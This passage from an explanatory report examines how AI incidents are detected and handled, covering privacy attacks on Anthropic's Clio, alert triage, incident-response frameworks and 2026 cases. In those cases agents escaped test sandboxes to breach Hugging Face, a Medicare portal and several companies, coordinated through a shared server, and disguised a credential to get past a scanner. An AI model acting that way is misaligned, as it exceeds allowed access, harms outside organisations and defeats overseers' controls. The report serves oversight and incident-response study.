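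The Stanford group found that people handed consequential tasks to Claude in more than half of conversations, although earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. This finding depends on Claude's classification of each conversation, and the researchers couldn't read the originals to check the classifications. They could test their questions beforehand on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations.

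The wording of a question can produce reports of problems that don't exist. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to criticise its behaviour in every conversation, it will find something to criticise even where it behaved well. If 95 conversations in 100 are faultless and the question has no "nothing notable" option, the results could show problems in all 100. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had made them misleading.

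### Two tests of Clio's privacy

Before publishing the pilot's data, Anthropic gave researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They identified nobody but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, reached a less reassuring result by assuming a stronger attacker, who plants conversations in the data before Clio processes them. They tested a local copy of Clio on about 1,000 real WildChat conversations plus artificial medical ones. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom and tried to learn the target's disease.

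With Claude models running the copy, the best attack found the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guesses based on the known facts alone. An attacker who answered only when a summary seemed to reveal the disease did so for 17% of targets and was right every time. The main experiments left out Clio's final privacy check, but Annamalai and colleagues tested such checks separately and found that they missed major leaks.

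More data made the attack much harder. With 100,000 conversations and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the attack revealed the disease for 2% of targets, again without errors.

Anthropic had considered planted conversations and judged the danger far too small to justify the effort. It reasoned that an attacker wouldn't know a study's dates in advance, and that the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design, and that malicious users reportedly create very large numbers of conversations.

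Random sampling is the strongest protection against an attacker targeting one person. If a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, the victim's conversation has only a 1-in-400 chance of being included, and the attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations for the sample to include 49, the number used in most of the experiments. The attack is therefore impractical against most individuals, but it shows that Clio's safeguards can fail together. The Imperial College audit doesn't contradict this, because Anthropic's threat model assumed an attacker who works only from published data.

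A formal guarantee would hold even against attackers that nobody had thought of. The best-known is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect what an organisation publishes. If *D* and *D′* are datasets that differ only in one person's data, *M* is the method of analysis and *S* is any set of possible results, then

$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)$$

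With ε = 0.1, adding someone's conversations can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. Tamkin and colleagues thought such guarantees were hard to apply to Clio's detailed written descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues report that a newer system, URANIA, does provide formal guarantees. Stronger guarantees generally require more random noise, which makes small groups harder to detect.

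### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how the model is used once someone downloads it. If the shop ran such a model on its own server, the developer would not receive the conversations, so no retention rule or court order could make the developer produce them. For example, Annamalai and colleagues ran copies of Clio on models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families using a single graphics processor, and the developers of those models could not observe it.

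The developer also cannot recall a faulty model. It can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but existing copies will keep working. Someone who has modified a copy may have to redo the modifications to apply the correction. If the shop rents access to an open-weight model from a cloud company, that company can see the traffic and replace the model, but it controls only the copies it runs.

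A deployer that runs its own copy of a model can see more. It can keep the same version for years, which rules out silent updates by the provider, and it can record the probability of every token. Outside researchers can also examine the model directly. But a small organization may lack the staff to do any of this, and nobody can count how many copies are in use or track what people do with them.

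### Personal accounts at work

An employer has a similar blind spot when staff use AI services through their own accounts. An attendee quoted by Rao and colleagues described the problem as "not knowing who's using what systems where", including on personal devices. An employer can block websites on its own computers, but not on an employee's phone. If an employee copies a wrong refund rule from a personal chatbot into an email, the shop's logs will contain the email but won't show where the rule came from.

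Personal accounts also bypass the protections in a company's contracts. Suppose an employee pasted a customer's complaint into a personal ChatGPT account in June 2025 and deleted the conversation the same day. The court order would have required OpenAI to keep the conversation, but it would not have applied if the employee had used the company's Enterprise account.

### How much should outsiders see?

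Anthropic itself argues for wider access. A few companies hold most of the data on how people use AI, and the analyses they publish often answer the companies' own questions. Independent researchers can study public datasets instead, but these may not represent ordinary use. Stein and colleagues add that judging the effects of AI requires evidence linking its use to what happens afterwards, which no party in the refund case could supply alone. According to Rao and colleagues, the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, since followed by a 2025 edition, listed a lack of information sharing as a persistent problem.

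Privacy is a serious objection to publishing conversations, and the attack on Clio shows that even summaries carry some risk. Privacy is a weaker objection to publishing totals for very large groups or to letting a few auditors examine records under supervision.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that companies are also discouraged from publishing usage data, even when doing so would serve the public, because it could reveal their user base to competitors. A regulator could receive the same data in confidence, so this objection applies mainly to public disclosure.

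The security objection is that a detailed account of how people defeat a safeguard would help others do the same. In the pilot, Anthropic shared most of what it learned about misuse but redacted or removed descriptions of how users got around its protections. This affected 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, so the objection seems to justify withholding a small part of the data. But the figures come from one company's own review, and outsiders can't check whether it withheld the right part.

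Anthropic also kept control of access in the pilot. It chose three groups it already knew and trusted, ran every analysis on its own servers and excluded data from Team, Enterprise and API customers. The results therefore don't cover products that other companies build on Claude, such as a shop's assistant. They also leave out what happened to people after their conversations.

A deployer could supply some of that missing information without sharing any conversations. For each confirmed error, the shop could send the provider the model version, the time and a short code meaning "wrong refund rule", with no customer's name or message. The provider could then count these reports across all 300 shops and see whether they increased after an update. To find out why the model made a mistake, it would still have to ask the shop for the conversation.

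## How do incidents come to light, and why are many found late?

An organisation can learn of harm caused by its AI system through an automated alarm, a later review of its own records, a complaint, an outside researcher or a journalist. These sources tend to reveal different problems.

| Route | What it tends to find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers and alarms | Known kinds of misuse and unusual technical activity, sometimes within minutes | Harm that nobody defined in advance, such as a fluent wrong answer |
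| Internal review | Patterns across many sessions, and old events that look important only in hindsight | Anything the company has deleted or may not read |
| Reports by users or victims | Harm that somebody feels and can connect to the system | Harm that its victims can't see |
| Outside researchers | Changes in a model's behaviour, and the causes of known incidents | Events in records that the company keeps private |
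| The press | Incidents that a company decided not to announce | Ordinary errors that don't make news |

The table generalises from published cases, so it leaves out incidents that nobody has found. A complaint would probably reveal the shop's wrong refund rule. A classifier would be more likely than a complaint to reveal a request for help making a weapon, because the person asking has no reason to complain.

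### Rare harm and false alarms

Automated alarms are usually the fastest route, but when harm is rare most of the alerts are false. Take a provider that handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. There are 100 harmful conversations, so staff get 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. The same calculation as for the sepsis alerts gives the share of alerts that are true:

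$$\frac{0.95\times0.00001}{0.95\times0.00001+0.001\times0.99999}\approx0.94\%$$

A better catch rate would hardly change this. Catching every harmful conversation would add five true alerts a day, while cutting the false-flag rate to 0.01% would remove 9,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be true, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 105,000.

At ten minutes each, reading all 10,095 alerts would take about 210 full-time staff. Providers can reduce the work by reviewing in tiers. A cheap detector screens every conversation, a stronger language model checks the ones it flags, and people read the alerts that remain. At the price Li reported for a strong model judge, grading every conversation would cost about $15,600 a day, but grading only the flagged ones would cost about $16. The table assumes that the stronger model keeps 90% of the true alerts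 and 2% of the false ones.

| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the stronger model | 86 | 200 | 30% |

Six people could read the remaining 286 conversations, but they would never see 14 of the 100 harmful ones. It is also optimistic to assume that the stronger model keeps only 2% of the false alerts if the same things mislead both programs. For example, both might flag a crime novelist's questions about poison. If the stronger model kept 20% of the false alerts, people would have to read nearly 2,100 conversations, and only 4% would be harmful.

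Tiers also make changes in the amount of harm easier to see. If harmful conversations doubled to 200 a day, the detector's alerts would rise by 95, less than the typical random variation of about 100 in a daily count of 10,000. The number of alerts left after the stronger model's review would rise by 85, from 286 to 371, which is about five times the typical random variation in that count.

The harmful conversations the detector misses are harder to count. Only five of the nearly 10 million unflagged conversations are harmful, so staff who read 10,000 at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding any. The provider has to estimate the catch rate by testing the detector on known harmful examples, which shows little about kinds of harm that nobody thought to include.

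People who see many false alerts tend to stop taking them seriously, a problem called alert fatigue. Someone who reads 100 of the detector's alerts a day will find about one harmful conversation on average, and none on 39% of days. Dismissing an alert quickly will usually be right, so the habit is hard to resist. After the stronger model screens the alerts, nearly one in three is true, so careful reading finds a harmful conversation more often.

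Combining weak signals can also reduce false alarms. Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models and datasets, uses a language model to sort its security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company discovered an intrusion in July 2026 because several signals together pointed to one. Suppose three independent signals each appear falsely on 1% of 10,000 machines a day. Each signal alone causes 100 false alarms a day, but all three appear falsely on the same machine only about once in 100 days. Requiring all three also means catching fewer intrusions. If an intrusion sets off each signal 80% of the time, it sets off all three only 51% of the time.

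### What the laboratories have published

AI companies seldom publish how often harmful events appear in their records, but Anthropic did so after finding that its models had broken into real organisations during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six runs, or about 1 in 23,500, had led to unauthorised access. This figure includes only the cases the search found, and the tests asked models to attack computers, so it doesn't indicate the rate in customers' conversations.

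A targeted search can be manageable. On those 141,006 runs, the hypothetical detector above would flag about six true cases and 141 false ones, and one person could read all of them in about three days at ten minutes each. OpenAI later searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The same detector would produce a million false alerts for every billion runs.

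OpenAI now also sorts alerts about its internal agents by severity. Monitors examine the models' written reasoning and actions. When a monitor flags something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, according to its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the work.

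OpenAI says this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that judgement after studying the incident, and its description of the monitors doesn't include a false-alarm rate. A system that paged people every night would also have paged them before the breach, but staff would soon stop trusting it.

### Four intrusions in 2026

The detection lag is the time from the start of an incident until the responsible organisation learns of it. The table gives the lag for four cases in which AI models got into other organisations' computers without permission. The dates for the Hugging Face and Claude cases come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports. Information Age took most of the Medicare dates from documents that Australia's government tabled in parliament. The dates for Google's Gemini come from News' *Google confirms AI model breached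 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting.

| Case | Setting | Start | Developer knew | Discoverer | Detection lag | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Internal test | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the intrusion; OpenAI traced it to its agents | 9 days | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
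| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Internal training and evaluation | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI, in a review of past runs | Up to 54 days | 24 September (Australian government) |
| Claude models and three organisations | Test with an outside firm | April (earliest) | 24 July | Anthropic, in a review of past runs | 85 to 114 days | 30 July (Anthropic) |
| Gemini and three companies | Test by the same outside firm | May | End of July | The testing firm, which alerted Google | About 2 to 3 months | 18 September (Google, after a newspaper asked) |

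By 15 July all four series of intrusions had begun, and the public knew of none of them.

The lags depend on which event counts as the start and whose knowledge counts as the organisation's. The nine days for Hugging Face run from 11 July, when OpenAI's agents first got data out of its production systems. But other agents at OpenAI had got around the internet restrictions before them, by 26 May, and counting from that date gives 55 days. An internal team observed some of that earlier activity around the time it happened, so arguably OpenAI knew almost at once but the information didn't reach the people who could have acted on it.

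### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do. It had also tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they began to exchange messages through a shared server.

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning of its research network. According to OpenAI, responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked the server offline, responders found that somebody or something had gained administrator control of it. They revoked credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume on 7 July. The leaders of incident response still didn't know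 how significant the agents' messages were.

The next day, agents reached the internet again through another weakness. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which they had identified as a likely source of solutions to the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

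Staff investigated the alert and found its source, so alert fatigue doesn't explain the decision in June very well. They seem to have regarded a test that misbehaved inside the company's own network as a smaller problem than an intruder. OpenAI is now defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop an experiment.

### Connecting the two investigations

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. On 19 July another alert at OpenAI revealed unusual use of internal accounts, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face.

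OpenAI's responders found the link on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own investigation, and its records also contained the name of OpenAI's server. Each company had part of the evidence, as the shop and the courier did in the refund example. If Hugging Face had kept quiet until it had identified the attacker, OpenAI might have taken longer to see the connection.

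Containing the incident took longer than discovering it. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the tests, disabled 311 message repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down another version still in use. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials.

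For its own investigation, the victim, Hugging Face, wanted to use language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used an open-weight model on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

Outside researchers investigated after the discovery. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days' work at OpenAI's offices for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A shorter post by Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI chose those dates as the scope of the incident, which excludes the warnings in May and June. OpenAI could also redact the report, but the investigators say that,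 apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Six days is short for such work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, which would trace the behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months. Narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner.

### How one discovery led to others

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The search was quick because the evidence had been in its transcripts since April and Anthropic now knew what to look for. Anthropic says that monitoring the test logs in real time, or checking beforehand whether the test machines could reach the internet, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

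Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the security firm that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of that company's data.

Anthropic told Irregular and the victims on 27 July, and Irregular alerted Google to the breaches by Gemini at the end of the month. The dates suggest, but do not confirm, that Anthropic's discovery led Irregular to check its work for other clients. In the Gemini case too, the causes included an open internet connection and a name shared with a real company.

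Anthropic was able to contact two of the three victim organisations, and neither had detected anything. One of its models had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers. The public registry's security system removed the package after about an hour, but this did not alert Anthropic, which learned of the incident only from its search in July.

Australia's government didn't detect the Medicare intrusion either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

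In that case, much of the delay came after discovery. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, 83 days after the event. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and Information Age reports that it took nine days from the email for the prime minister's office and several national security bodies to hear of it. Faster detection at OpenAI would have shortened only part of the 97 days between the intrusion and the public announcement.

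Google told the affected companies but not the public. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google didn't consider the behaviour misaligned, because the model stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real, and saw no harm that required disclosure. Jack Cable of the security company Corridor, a critic quoted by A News, replied that models were "doing actual cyberattacks". Google's reasoning defends the model better than it justifies not telling the public, because other developers could have used the warning about open internet connections even if nobody had suffered any damage.

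### What this means for products in use

None of the four cases involved a product in use by customers. Three were tests of hacking ability, but the Medicare case is less clear. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places it in "internal training and evaluation", while Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) describes OpenAI's research team using an agent to look up public spending on medicines. That would be closer to an internal deployment, and a customer could give an agent a similar task.

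The cases are therefore weak evidence of how often products break into other computers. Customers rarely ask for an attack, and products have extra safeguards. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the software and system prompt from its coding product could reduce attacks on systems outside the test to less than 1% of their original rate. It also reports that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. Anthropic likewise says that its product safeguards would have blocked what its models did, but both companies are assessing their own products.

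However, incidents could be harder to find in a product than in a test. Anthropic could read its test transcripts three months later because it had kept them and no customer's privacy was at stake. If the Medicare intrusion had happened in API traffic, which OpenAI normally deletes after 30 days, a review 54 days later might have found nothing. The deployer's logs might then be the only record of what the agent did.

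Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security draws a similar lesson in Infosecurity Magazine. He argues that if a well-resourced laboratory can't see what its own agent is doing to someone else's system, organisations that deploy agents should assume they can't either unless they monitor the agents' actions in real time. Security companies benefit from that advice, but the four cases support it.

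A system may also behave differently when someone is observing it, so good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence than it may seem of how it behaves at other times.

### What incident databases can count

Public databases collect incidents from many companies, which should make recurring problems easier to spot. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors organise them around published reports of harm or near harm. The OECD's monitor uses software to gather news articles and separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity, so a trend that appears in both is only one piece of evidence.

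Incident databases are useful for finding examples and for showing that a kind of failure has happened at least once. A hospital that plans to buy a triage system can look up what went wrong with similar ones. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from these databases, because nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how often people used the systems without trouble. If 1,000 incidents happen every year and the share that reaches the news rises from 1% to 2%, the count doubles from 10 to 20 even though the systems are no more dangerous.

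News coverage also affects when incidents seem to happen. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the monitor, is dated 1 September, although the breaches took place between April and July. A chart based on such dates would show a rise in late summer, partly because detection had improved once companies started to search their records and journalists started to ask questions.

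The same entry shows how much an incident count depends on the unit. It covers breaches at three organisations, but counting test runs would give six, and the malicious package alone ran on 15 computers. The count also depends on the criteria for harm. A database that requires actual harm might leave out the Gemini case if its editors accepted Google's account, while one that includes near misses would count it.

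Using public incident counts to compare companies is riskier still. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, notes that Google had been one of the only AI laboratories without a disclosed security lapse. Until 18 September, a count of public incidents would therefore have made Google look safer than Anthropic, which had searched its records and published what it found. Buyers who relied on such counts would reward companies for not disclosing incidents.

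Harm spread thinly over many people may never enter an incident database. Suppose a program that screens job applications lowers one group's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. Among 100,000 applicants from that group, about 1,000 lose an interview, but none of them can tell, since 90% would have had no interview anyway, and journalists have no event to report. If an employer had recorded which group each applicant belonged to, comparing 20,000 applicants from that group with 20,000 similar applicants from another would give it about a 93% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

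## What happens once an incident has been found?

Once an organisation knows about an incident, it has to judge how serious it is, stop the harm, and find and fix the cause, often before it has all the facts. The usual guide for computer security is NIST's Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025). When the previous revision was published in 2012, most incidents were over in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

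The guide covers events that endanger information or computer systems without lawful authority, or that break laws or security policies. This clearly includes a hacked shop assistant, but may not include a wrong refund rule that nobody planted. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adapts the procedure to AI and also counts drift, harmful outputs and bias as incidents. However, its six sample playbooks (step-by-step instructions for one kind of incident) and five case studies all deal with attacks, so a shop whose assistant gives wrong answers without being attacked has to work out many of the details itself.

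### Triage

Triage means checking that a reported incident is real and deciding how urgent it is. Nelson and colleagues suggest weighing factors such as the system's importance, the effect on services and data, and how easily the organisation can recover. They advise against handling incidents in order of arrival.

Suppose the shop learns that an old returns policy has led its assistant to approve 20 late refunds a day, at $80 each. An hour later it learns that the assistant has shown one customer another customer's home address. The shop should probably deal with the address first, because it can absorb the $1,600 a day that the refunds cost, but nobody can make the address secret again.

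One complaint makes it hard to judge how many people an AI fault has affected, because the fault may appear in only some conversations. Nelson and colleagues warn that if responders search only superficially beyond the known targets, an incident can continue elsewhere unnoticed. In the refund example, the shop would search its traces for every conversation in which the system retrieved the old policy.

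### Containment and evidence

Containment stops an incident from spreading. The right measure depends on how the system works. CoSAI suggests quarantining the data source if a model searches documents, resetting its memory if it remembers past conversations, and disabling its tools if it is an agent.

Some of these measures destroy evidence. If the shop deletes the old policy and rebuilds its search index, it may no longer be able to show why the assistant found that document. CoSAI therefore recommends copying the model's weights and the state of the document database before containment. It also recommends keeping the raw outputs, since the same prompt may not produce them again.

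Copying takes time, and the shop is losing money. It can disable the payment tool immediately, because that destroys nothing. It can then copy the documents, prompt and settings before removing the old policy. It should also ask the model's provider to preserve the relevant records before they are routinely deleted.

Security teams sometimes let an intruder continue so they can watch him. Nelson and colleagues want lawyers to discuss this first, and warn that the delay in stopping him can be dangerous. Teams have less reason to let a fault continue when no attacker caused it, because engineers can study it by replaying recorded inputs with the tools disconnected.

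Nelson and colleagues also suggest considering how long each containment measure should last, for example a few hours, two weeks or permanently. This is useful for system prompts, where an emergency instruction can easily stay in place after the problem has been solved.

### Why AI faults resist the usual repair

Once found, some faults in AI systems, such as an outdated document or a misconfigured server, are as easy to correct as a wrong refund deadline in ordinary software. But if the model has learned the wrong behaviour, there is no line of code to change. Naveed and colleagues list several responses to faults in production, including correcting data, changing the configuration, rolling back or retraining the model, and restricting what the system can do. The table compares these and some related options.

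| Repair | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a document or data feed | The model followed a wrong source | Doesn't help with errors the model invents |
| Change the system prompt | Harm is continuing and an instruction can describe the fault | The model may not follow it, and other answers may change |
| Filter outputs | The bad outputs share a recognisable pattern | Misses some bad answers and blocks some good ones |
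| Disable a tool or topic | One function causes most of the harm | Customers lose that function |
| Roll back | The fault began with a recent change | Needs a working old version, and undoes improvements |
| Retrain | The fault persists and there are good examples of correct behaviour | Slow, and can break other behaviour |
| Switch the system off | The harm is severe and nothing narrower contains it | Everyone loses the service |

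Filters are quick to add but imprecise. A rule that blocks the phrase "30 days" would miss "a month" and block a correct answer about a 30-day guarantee. Suppose the shop's filter catches 80% of the 20 wrong answers produced each day and wrongly blocks 1% of the 4,980 correct ones. It stops 16 wrong answers and about 50 correct ones a day, and four wrong answers still reach customers. That may be acceptable for a few days while engineers look for the cause.

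A rollback is the best choice when an update caused the fault and the old version still works. A team can combine it with a faster measure such as a prompt change, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But a rollback can fail if the systems around the model have changed since the update. If the order database now uses a different date format, for example, the old version may misread every order. A deployer also can't return to a model that its provider has withdrawn, unless the model is open-weight and the deployer kept a copy. If the fault comes from a change in the outside world, such as a new virus that makes a sepsis model less accurate, the previous version will probably be no better.

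Retraining can remove a fault that prompts and filters only hide, but it adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. Suppose a model gets 4,900 of 5,000 test questions right, and retraining corrects 80 of its 100 errors but breaks 1% of the answers that were right. Accuracy rises from 98% to 98.6%, but the model now gets 49 questions wrong that it used to get right. The shop therefore has to test much more than the refund question. If the shop rents the model, it may not be able to retrain it.

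### Checking the repair

One correct answer after a repair is very weak evidence that the repair worked. If the assistant gave the wrong refund rule 1% of the time and the repair did nothing, the assistant would still have about a 5% chance of answering correctly 300 times in a row.

CoSAI recommends trying to reproduce the original attack and restoring service in phases with closer monitoring. Nelson and colleagues add that an organisation should check its backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them, and should use set criteria to declare the recovery finished. Without such criteria, a team under pressure might close the incident as soon as complaints stop.

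The failure should then become a permanent test. The shop could add the customer's question to its nightly prompts, along with rewordings of it and related questions about gifts and exchanges. If it adds only the exact question, a later model could pass the test and still give the wrong deadline to a customer who words it differently.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes most of this procedure in one case. The model involved had disproved a mathematical conjecture and could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some of its staff access, monitored the results, and found failures that its pre-release tests had missed.

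In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for submissions on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In another case, a scanner blocked an access credential, so the model split it into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran.

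OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. A series of actions can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable, so OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole series and can pause a session until the user has examined it.

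To check these safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions and missed only low-severity ones. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI gives no counts and notes that the model doesn't always attempt the same action in a replay. The severity ratings are also debatable. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. It might be rated more severe on a scale based on what could have happened.

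OpenAI then restored limited access. In a post on 20 July 2026, it said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. OpenAI had quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already copied the method, and several later records cite it. The copying did no obvious damage, but a leaked customer file would have been just as hard to retrieve.

### Telling those affected

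Nelson and colleagues distinguish four kinds of communication: coordinating with the people who are helping, formally notifying those affected, informing the public, and sharing technical information with other organisations. Some notifications have legal deadlines, which later sections cover.

The shop's message should depend on what each customer can still do. A customer who was told she had 30 days to return the coat she bought last week can still meet the real 14-day limit if she hears in time. For someone who has already missed the limit, a correction alone won't help, and the shop should consider honouring the promise. The Air Canada decision suggests that a tribunal might make the shop pay anyway.

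Contacts need to be in place before an incident, or a warning may go unread, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare intrusion did at first. Nelson and colleagues recommend that an organization arrange in advance how to reach affected parties and carefully monitor reports from outsiders, including claims that the organization's systems are attacking someone else's.

### Who may switch a system off?

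Nelson and colleagues want an organisation's policy to specify which roles may disconnect or shut down its technology. In CoSAI's example, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and lawyers are consulted. Consulting them shouldn't delay an urgent shutdown.

A simple calculation helps to decide how much evidence a pause requires. If *p* is the probability that an alert is real, *H* the harm from continuing during the investigation and *C* the cost of pausing, then a pause is worthwhile when

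$$pH>C$$

Suppose an hour without the assistant costs the shop $200 in extra staff time, and an hour of wrong refunds would cost $2,000. Pausing the assistant makes sense if the alert has more than a 10% chance of being real, so the employee on duty should be able to do it without waiting for a manager. At a hospital, switching off sepsis alerts could delay treatment, which makes *C* much larger and justifies involving senior doctors.

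Restarting a system is usually less urgent than pausing it, so a restart can require more senior approval. CoSAI recommends leadership approval at key stages of recovery. Senior approval also means that the employee who paused the system doesn't have to defend the decision alone while colleagues press for a restart.

### When provider and deployer each hold half the controls

The shop can edit its prompt and documents, disable tools or take its assistant offline. Only the provider can repair the underlying model, and withdrawing the model may interrupt service at hundreds of other businesses. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) warns that triage stalls when an incident involves several companies and nobody has assigned the work in advance.

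The framework names exactly one accountable party for each component. It gives the example of an attacker who tricks a chatbot into revealing personal data.

| Party | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to the trick, and documentation of known weaknesses |
| Cloud or platform provider | Isolation that limits how far the damage spreads |
| Application developer | Input checks and limits on the data the chatbot can reach |
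| Deployer | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and response procedures |

The principle is sensible, but the framework doesn't always follow it. When a company builds its assistant on a rented AI platform, the framework marks responsibility for retrieved documents as "shared", and these were the component that failed in the coat refund. The framework also leaves the consequences of failure to laws and contracts, so the shop would need to settle with its supplier who is responsible for the documents and what happens after a failure.

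Nelson and colleagues recommend that contracts define when a service provider may act on a customer's behalf, for example by deactivating a service immediately. Each party should also be free to use its own controls before they agree on the cause. For example, a shop could disable refunds while the provider investigates the model, without either admitting fault first.

Shutdown controls also need testing. For agents that work with little or no human supervision, CoSAI calls for a test every month or after each deployment. The test should confirm that the control stops every copy of the agent, because OpenAI at first missed a running copy after the Hugging Face intrusion.

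### OpenAI's training pause in August 2026

A developer can also contain a risk by stopping work on models it hasn't released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, gives two reasons for acting: the Hugging Face intrusion, and preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's risk policy. Astra had no part in the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

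The pause covered only part of the company's work. The table combines OpenAI's statements with Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

| Work | What happened |
|---|---|
| Certain frontier training, including some for Astra | Stopped for two weeks, then smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Certain larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra | Stayed on hold for longer; OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August |
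| Other research and customer products | Continued |

OpenAI says it used the time to improve network isolation, monitoring and alignment training, and to set stricter requirements for the larger runs. It told Fortune that the changes came at "great cost". Experts separately estimated that computing for its investigation of the intrusion cost $4 million to $15 million.

Limiting the pause to the riskiest work made it less disruptive and therefore easier to sustain. But OpenAI chose the scope, wrote the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. The restart on 28 August is evidence that the company was satisfied, but not that the new safeguards were sufficient.

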